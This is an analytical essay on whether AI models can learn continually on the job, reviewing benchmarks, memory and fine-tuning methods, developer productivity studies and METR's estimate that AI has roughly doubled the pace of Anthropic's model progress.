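Models do learn within a session. When Patel rewrote several paragraphs of an essay he was writing with a model, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but it lost that understanding of his style when the session ended. He guessed that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

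Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) gives an example from a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel agreed, but pointed out that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that a job includes a hundred such small tasks a day, so nobody is going to build a training pipeline for each one.

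Patel also argued that AI companies' spending counts against short timelines. They pay to train models on Excel and web browsers, which would be pointless if models could soon pick up such skills by themselves. But the spending could make sense even then, because training a model on Excel once is cheaper than having each copy learn it separately, as Patel partly concedes. His argument is stronger for skills that only one firm needs.

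Karpathy made a similar case in October 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*), where he predicted a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. He compared an agent to an intern and said nobody would hire agents yet because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well, and wouldn't remember what their employer told them. He based the ten-year estimate on intuition, after about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

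Two months later he was calling coding agents "alien tools". They still lacked continual learning, so his change of view mostly shows how much more useful an agent can become without it. It is weak evidence about jobs where the necessary knowledge isn't in a code repository.

### How many examples a model needs

Data efficiency is a separate problem, because a model could keep everything it learned and still need far more examples than a person. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, first trained on 971,000 recorded human games. If each game lasted ten minutes, that is more than 18 years of non-stop play. AlphaStar then practised much more against versions of itself. If an office agent needed 100 times as many corrections as a person, it would need 500 reminders to change a habit that a person changes after five.

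Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's June essay that AI learning differs from human learning only in degree. In his view, people at work mostly notice whether something went well or badly and then adjust, which is much like reinforcement learning. He said AI was worse than people at judging its own work and learned less from each update, but was improving at both. He also expected AI research to be fully automated before models learned as efficiently as the best people.

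Greenblatt put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, the equivalent of over 3,000 lifetimes. On these rough figures, existing hardware would be enough to make a model vastly superhuman if it could learn as much per example as a person, with similar computation.

Companies can partly make up for poor data efficiency by pooling what many copies learn. One reader of Patel's December essay imagined a company whose AI needs 1,000 times as much data as a person but has tens of thousands of copies collecting it. With 10,000 copies, the AI would learn a common job about ten times faster than a person. The reader made an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Pooling would also help less with the biologist's slides, since only one laboratory has them.

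### A zero for long-term memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
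| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The storage tests include remembering the gist of a story and applying a user's correction later without a reminder. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks the same ability into three parts and gives both models zero on each.

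These scores are good evidence that two years of rapid progress, which more than doubled the total, did not improve this ability. But they are now old and don't show where Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra stands, and a model with a good memory file could presumably pass some of the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the abilities equally, so a model with no long-term storage could score 90% yet be useless in a job that depends on knowing the customers. They say that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

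### Whether imitation can produce a learner

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, makes the stronger claim in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating people who do. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text by people whose brains changed as they learned, but the finished model's weights are fixed. To imitate a learner over a long period, it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of changes in that person's brain without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks that won't work in practice.

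He illustrates this with a thought experiment:

1. Train a language model on data from which somebody has removed all linear algebra, including everything that depends on it.
2. Put linear algebra textbooks in its context window.
3. Ask it hard questions that the textbooks don't answer.

Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. To understand eigenvectors, a reader first has to understand matrices and how to multiply them. A model processes each new token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and in that pass it would have to make sense of all the ideas that build on one another. It can write notes to itself, but unlike a student, who changes as she reads, it would read them with the same weights, so Byrnes thinks it couldn't follow the notes any better than the textbook.

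Critics in the post's comments think notes can do more than that. When a model writes down a conclusion, it turns the result of its last layers into input for its first, so it can build on an idea over many passes. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations it can use. One critic agrees that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but doubts that automating AI research requires inventing a field as deep as linear algebra.

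Nobody has run the experiment. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are some evidence against a broad version of Byrnes's claim, because the Fermat agents proved nearly 30,000 theorems that build on one another, presumably without any change to their weights. But they had a published proof and familiar concepts to work from. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a better test, if somebody can work out whether its 17 million lines contain new concepts.

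Even if Byrnes is right, his argument applies only to models that learn by imitation alone and then stay fixed. He allows that software could collect a model's experience and repeatedly retrain the model on it, although he doubts this would work. If it did, the training software would be doing the learning.

### Longer contexts, notes and retrieval

The simplest remedy is to keep everything in the context window. Karpathy compares a model's weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and its context to working memory. In the same conversation, Patel gave figures for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Its weights store about 0.07 bits for each token it read in training, while its working record of the context takes up 320 kilobytes per token, around 35 million times as much.

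That detail helps models learn well within a session, but it also makes the method hard to extend to a whole job. An agent that reads and writes a million tokens per working day would accumulate about 125 million in six months, and at Llama's rate the record would fill 40 terabytes. Newer designs can store less per token, but the scaffold eventually has to discard something.

Written notes carried over from one session to the next are far smaller, but they lose details. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would undo an improvement they had worked out together once a summary had left out the explanation for it.

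Retrieval keeps a larger store outside the context and fetches only the entries that look relevant. It can handle years of records, but the agent has to know what to look for. A search for "invoice template" may not bring up a note that the customer hates being reminded about money.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) compared these methods on six kinds of work. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table and column names. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that learns how the database works should need fewer queries as it goes on. Halfway through, the database's structure changes, and part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

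A strong model can do well on such tasks without learning anything, so the researchers also ran each system with no experience of the earlier questions. They defined the gain from experience as

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40% from scratch and 55% with experience, it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, so its gain is 25%. The table shows the average gains for two models.

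| How the system keeps its experience | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| Retrieval of the ten most relevant memories | 20.2% | not tested |
| Playbook updated after each problem | 8.6% | not tested |
| Coding agent with automatic summaries | 14.6% | 23.9% |

Keeping the full history worked as well as any more elaborate method, and the playbook cost over three times as much for less than half the gain. Most systems kept relying on early conclusions after feedback showed those conclusions were wrong, or gave too much weight to the latest result. A stronger model didn't necessarily learn more. With its full history, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than Sonnet 4.6.

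The best gain is low, but 100% may not be possible, because nobody knows the best way to learn many of these tasks. The ranking may also not carry over to a real job. Each sequence had only tens of problems, which favours keeping everything, whereas an agent working for six months would have to rely on notes or retrieval. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad did carry more knowledge across changes in the environment than the other systems.

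All of these models had to use memory tools that their training may not have prepared them for. *When Memories Get Good* proposes using reinforcement learning to reward a model for writing notes that help it later, with a penalty for length. This seems natural for companies to try, although the proposal includes no experiment.

### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning on use means training the model further on records of its own work. This could store a feel for the job that is hard to write down. One difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in 1989. When a network learns something new, it can overwrite what it learned before. Somebody also has to turn messy work records into good training examples. Training a model to reproduce good answers tends to build up knowledge steadily but is slow to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning replaces them faster but is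 sensitive to scoring errors.

A firm with its own fine-tuned copy also soon has to start again, because the developer releases a better model. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI made fine-tuning much faster with Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights that hold the document's content. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning.

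The most conventional option is to release new models frequently, training them on pooled data from deployed agents. In *AI 2027*, these updates become weekly and then daily, until a better method replaces them. Models learn general lessons this way, such as how to use a popular accounting program, but they mostly don't learn one client's preferences, because those are too rare to affect a shared model and the client may not want to share them.

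Finally, some architectures change part of their own weights while they read, a method called test-time training. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that models have enormous knowledge in their weights and room for hundreds of pages in context, but no way to move information between the two. It argues that a way to do this may be closer than people assume. That could be right. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes weights, so their results are no evidence against it. Updating weights would make safety testing harder, because a model could change after it passed.

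### Jobs with several stages

A newer test, *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026), resembles a job more closely. It has 120 tasks, each with five assignments for the same worker. In one task, an engineer maintains an older processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the company's chips, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix, gets the result through a security review and writes warnings for customers. It has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and later assignments use earlier findings.

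The best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of all stages with one attempt at each. When it could see which part of a failed attempt was wrong and try again, it passed 47.7%. It finished all five stages in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%).

The low figure for whole tasks is mostly due to compounding. In the runs with a second attempt, Opus 5 passed 86% of first stages, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the second to fifth stages it reached. Those rates multiply to 23%. They don't decline steadily, although the tasks that reach stage five are probably the easier ones. Opus 5 also fails a stage if it misses any one of about 27 requirements, so many failures may have nothing to do with learning.

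The researchers note that isolating learning would require a separate experiment, in which they erased the agent's memory before each task and compared the results. Their comparison of scaffolds offers weaker evidence. The same six models averaged 28.2% of stages with one scaffold and 16.8% with another, and differences in how the scaffolds handle memory may partly explain the gap.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

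ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence that models can learn something new quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of abilities that people have and AI lacks, released this set of simple turn-based games in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so the player has to experiment to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then use that knowledge on harder levels.

The score depends on how efficiently the player learns. The rules at launch scored a level by dividing the number of actions a human newcomer needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. An AI that finished a level with twice as many actions as the person got 25%, and one that needed ten times as many got 1%. People could solve all the games, while leading models scored under 1%. The models may still have finished more than 1% of the levels, because slow successes added almost nothing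 to the score.

By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. If it finished every level with equal efficiency, that score would mean it needed only about an eighth more actions than the human baseline. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, and ARC Prize verified both results.

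This is a serious problem for the claim that models can't learn efficiently from experience. The best ones now need about as many tries within a game as a person does. The training that made this possible surely used far more data than a person gets, and developers can build similar games for models to practise on. But an employer cares much more about how quickly a model learns on the job than about how much training it needed beforehand. The rise does look steeper than it was because the score is squared, so a model that goes from ten times the human number of actions to twice the human number rises from 1% to 25%.

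The results are much weaker evidence about whether a model could learn a job over months. A game's rules stay fixed and the screen shows the effect of each action at once, but in an office the rules change without notice, and an employee might learn in June that a decision made in March annoyed a client. Asawa and colleagues note that ARC-AGI-3 measures how a system picks up skills within one environment, whereas their own tasks require it to use what it learned on later problems. A model could also win every game by keeping a good record in its context, yet retain none of it the next day.

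Astra's 30-point jump between setups suggests that the surrounding software still limits how well a model learns, even over short periods. Some newer tests cover more of what a job needs. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has agents replay unfamiliar games and compares ways of carrying lessons from one attempt to the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) does something similar with a series of machine learning projects.

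### Whether a missing idea means a long wait

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI wouldn't be safely far away even if notes, retrieval and fine-tuning all fell short and it needed a new kind of system. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Nine years have passed without an equally big advance, so by this rule the typical wait for the next one is nine more.

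The chance of a shorter wait is larger than that might suggest. In the simplest version of the rule, if T years have passed since the last advance, the chance that the next one comes within t years is

P = t / (T + t)

For T = 9, this gives 25% within three years, which matches Alexander's figure. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, T is 16, so the chance takes a little over five years to reach 25%. The chances within two to three years, the range that company leaders give for AGI, are 18–25% for an advance like the transformer and 11–16% for one like deep learning.

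Alexander thinks these chances are too low, because the field has far more researchers than before and AI can help. He also expects a new idea to spread quickly. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power.

Alexander's argument is weaker if the next big advance doesn't solve this problem, and it might not. Reasoning models were a large advance in 2024, but they didn't give models a lasting memory. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1* disagrees with Alexander. If language models don't lead to AGI, the commenter sees no good reason to expect something much better within five or ten years, because neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's method without finding it. Alexander's rule of thumb is based on two or three dates and can't settle the disagreement, but it does show that a problem could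 need a new idea without being decades from a solution.

People inside the companies have been more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel. In November 2026 Patel still thought that models lacked basic learning abilities, so he presumably doesn't think Douglas's prediction has come true.

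Patel has changed his view of how much this matters for AI research. In December 2025 he found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. Less than a year later he expected superintelligence by 2030. A reader had made the main counterargument to him at the time, that if continual learning is five to 15 years away at the normal pace, AI that does most of the coding and helps with experiments could shorten that to one to three years.

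That would require research to go five times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was roughly twice the earlier pace, and only on well-defined tasks. If research on continual learning also doubled its pace and kept it up, five to 15 years of work would take two and a half to seven and a half years.

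## Whether AI speeds up programmers and AI research

AI can speed up people's work without learning to do their jobs. If it speeds up AI researchers enough, it could gain the abilities it still lacks sooner. The best records of how AI affects people's speed come from programmers, who adopted it early and whose tools log nearly everything they do.

### Trials with programmers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects, choosing at random which tasks they could use AI for. Dubach recounts that the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, when their tasks had taken 19% longer with it. The slowdown is out of date, because the tools were from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the developers' misjudgement still matters. If "20% faster" means 20% less time, their estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5.

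METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One wrote that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

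A few missing tasks like that can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer submits eight five-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and holds back one 20-hour task that AI would finish in two hours. The trial measures a saving of 4%, but the saving across all nine tasks is 33%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove a large speed-up either, since those in the first trial also felt faster.

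### A company that doubled its pull requests

Field studies avoid the refusal problem because nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they got merged each month. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools.

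Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase came from changes that affected everyone, which may include better models and automated code review.

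The 1.46 estimate is uncertain. Two methods that compare new users only with people who had not yet started gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. Those methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. Heavy users produced about three times as much as before, while light users produced no more, though this may be partly because productive people use AI more.

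The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

But the extra code still needed checking, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on far fewer of them. Developers didn't have to undo merged changes more often, which is mildly reassuring, though they would have undone only the mistakes they noticed.

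### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages of the process, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of automatic completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

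| Measure | Increase after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. Somebody has to review the code, decide whether the product is ready and release it, and more code can't replace that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, a low value, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For example, in a single stage where code and human effort matter equally, doubling the code alone would raise output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

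The bottleneck can move, however. One company hit a limit in code review and handed much of the reviewing to AI. If AI learns to do the next step well enough, the same amount of code could lead to many more releases. The gap may also be partly a delay, since code can ship months after somebody writes it and autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025 (Quartz, 2026).

Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app stores but no increase in how much people used new apps. This is weaker evidence of missing skills, because people have limited time for apps and even perfect AI programmers might not increase total use. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, which is most of what an AI company's programmers produce.

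### What adoption and revenue say about missing skills

At the end of 2025, people doing ordinary work used AI help on only 5.7% of their tasks, according to the figure Todd used to score forecasts. One explanation is that models lack skills employers need. If an agent could learn a job as a new employee does, a company could take it on without first rebuilding its procedures. The other explanation is ordinary obstacles, such as security rules, old software and busy managers. Slow adoption alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

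Comparisons within one company are more useful because most of the friction stays the same. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones it raised output by only 12%, an increase that could easily be chance, even though developers had the same tools and the same target. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, so the gap is what we would expect if agents struggle to learn a particular workplace. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may suit models better.

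Heavy adoption doesn't guarantee large gains either. Dubach cites six research efforts that found productivity gains of roughly 10% for whole organisations when 93% of developers used AI every month. Coding agents have spread since then. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of agent activity more than doubled after late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

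Revenue appears to support short timelines much more strongly. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would speed up even if neither company's growth rate increased.

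The revenue shows that customers value current models highly despite their missing skills. It is weaker evidence that models are gaining those skills, because customers spend most on work where those skills matter least. Spending can also grow far faster than output. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

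### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Unlike the evidence above, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic measures AI research, where the output is a better model. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use, but didn't try the unreleased models itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

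The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it. A model gets a higher score for doing well on harder benchmarks, so a model from 2024 can be compared with one from 2026 even when no single benchmark is informative about both.

METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. It got several answers:

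- In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Under other reasonable choices in the analysis, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, it was 1.4.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from assumptions such as how task difficulty is distributed. The index has no natural unit, so whether ten points near the top represent as much progress as ten points further down depends on those assumptions. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

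METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may understate its progress at the time, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the change. If its normal pace was a quarter faster than its pace in the comparison period, the figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

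Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. That judgment also relied on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason, quoted by METR, was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

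Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview rather than a lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible, but only Anthropic and METR have the full data on those models.

METR's independence had some limits. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and other work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic was about to sell shares and might also have liked a higher estimate of the speedup, but METR didn't simply repeat one. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but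 not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's private estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The weakest part of the public case is the claim that AI caused the faster progress. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

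If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast (Lifland and colleagues put it at 1.7). With the 1.4 estimate instead of a doubling, the same calculation gives 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so 1.3 would be at the top of his range, and 1.7 or 1.8 would be far above it.

All these figures are for well-specified tasks with gradable answers. METR says the link between the figures and wider real-world ability is uncertain, and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

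### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their labour is only one input to progress. Her estimate has three steps, each with its own assumptions.

1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers", the improvements in algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers have to supply all the extra speed. Cotra estimates that they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and widens this to two to three because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
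2. Finding new multipliers takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. To make discovery two to three times as fast with no extra growth in experiments, labour has to be worth four to nine times as much.
3. Ideas get harder to find. Hiring used to add labour fast enough to make up for this, but a company that progresses twice as fast also uses up its easy ideas twice as fast. AI therefore has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the uplift must be around ten.

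She uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that researchers could think, read, write and do everything else ten times as fast. Having ten times as many researchers would be worth much less.

The first step is easy to check. If compute multipliers provided a share s of the old rate of progress, doubling the total rate requires them to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast. That is 2.5 times if the share was two-thirds and three times if it was half, which matches her range. The table shows the first two steps for other speed-ups, using the same shares.

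| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Compute multipliers improve | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (METR's 1.4 estimate, 80% due to AI) | 1.5–1.6 times as fast | 2.1–2.6 times |
| 1.8 times (METR's main conclusion, 80% due to AI) | 2.2–2.6 times as fast | 4.8–6.8 times |
| 2 times (all of the doubling due to AI) | 2.5–3 times as fast | 6.3–9 times |
| 2.6 times (METR's upper figure, 80% due to AI) | 3.4–4.2 times as fast | 12–18 times |

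METR's range is thus compatible with anything from a modest uplift to an enormous one, even before the adjustment for harder ideas. The second step adds more uncertainty. Greenblatt has suggested giving labour a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5, which changes the uplift from 4–9 to 3.5–7.4. If experiments matter much more than labour, and labour's weight is only 0.3, the uplift becomes 10–39. An uplift of 39 seems implausible, so in that case it would be more natural to doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration.

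### What Anthropic's staff report

Cotra noticed that her figure of ten was close to Anthropic employees' own estimates. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system in October 2026, staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Their earlier estimates were much lower. wunan, who posts on the forum LessWrong, cites an earlier survey of heavy users with a median of 2x and a mean above 3x. In March 2026 the median was 4x. Greenblatt, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, questioned that figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, it would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work four hours for every hour that passed. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely.

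Such answers are likely to be too high. Developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. Enthusiasts may be more likely to vote in an informal poll, and colleagues can see the votes. Employees also tend to believe in their company's product. If the employees overestimated by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in the trial, 12 would become 8, but nobody knows whether the error stays the same size as AI improves.

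The value of people's work can also rise less than their speed. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold increase in the value of their work. At the same ratio, a 12-fold increase in speed would raise value roughly six- to eightfold. Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown among other developers.

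Anthropic has also used staff surveys to argue that the risk is low. Its February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence either way.

Output of code gives a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI tools took over much of the typing. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what it implies for research. In the simplest version of his model,

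U = M^β

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of a researcher's time that used to go on coding, and U is the overall uplift. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.8, assuming AI doesn't help with anything except code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

The result hardly changes if coding and other work are somewhat harder or easier to substitute for each other, but it depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be. If AI takes 1.8 lines to do what a person does in one, which is about what METR's 2025 trial suggested, the uplift falls to around two. Researchers may also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as Kwa's example of a web page that shows how a project's tasks depend on one another.

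The GitHub data suggest this problem is serious. Lines of code there rose 17.3-fold. Kwa's formula with the same β would predict a 4.2-fold gain, but developers released only 1.3 times as much software. Releases are a crude measure and Anthropic's engineers aren't typical, but the comparison makes even the figure of 2.5 look uncertain.

Kwa's model also makes Cotra's uplift of ten hard to reach through coding alone. If the growth between the first two quarters of 2026 had continued, Anthropic's engineers would have been producing roughly 15 times as much code by October as before. Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 3.9 for that increase. To reach ten, AI would also have to make the other half of a researcher's work nearly seven times as fast. That half includes reading results, discussing them and deciding what to try next.

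The estimates are much more consistent with each other if METR's lower one is right. AI would then have made overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, which requires a labour uplift of 2.1 to 2.6 before any adjustment for new ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's estimate of the uplift for the spring is 2.5. But METR saw evidence that outsiders haven't seen, and most of its team still settled on an overall speedup of two times.

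### Fast progress with weak judgment

Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quoted by Kwa, that AI was speeding up "engineering execution rather than research judgment". As of November, METR still rated the best models only borderline at designing evaluations. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions. So far, the acceleration seems to come mainly from people using much faster assistants.

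People can supply the judgment while AI does the rest, but the time they spend on it limits the total gain. If deciding what to do takes up a fifth of a researcher's time and AI can't shorten it, the researcher can never become more than five times as productive, however fast everything else gets. For a tenfold gain, those decisions must take less than a tenth of the time the whole job takes now. AI can shorten them without having good judgment, for instance by summarising results so that a person can decide sooner.

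Faster implementation can also make up for poor choices of what to try. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Suppose a researcher once tried only the best ideas, spending two days on each, and one in ten worked. That is one success every 20 working days. If an idea now takes two hours, the researcher can also try weaker ones. Even if only three in a hundred of those work, a success comes about every eight working days.

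Successes come 2.4 times as fast, even though the ideas are much worse. But each success now takes 33 experiments instead of ten, so this works only while experiments need little computing power or the company has plenty to spare.

The measurement may also favour progress that needs less judgment. AECI scores rise when models improve at tasks with clear answers, where a company can quickly tell whether a new training method worked. METR could have measured a real doubling on such tasks while progress on open-ended work sped up much less.

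AI's judgment may be improving as well. Tom's Hardware reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Working out what a vague request means takes some judgment, though a lot less than choosing a research direction.

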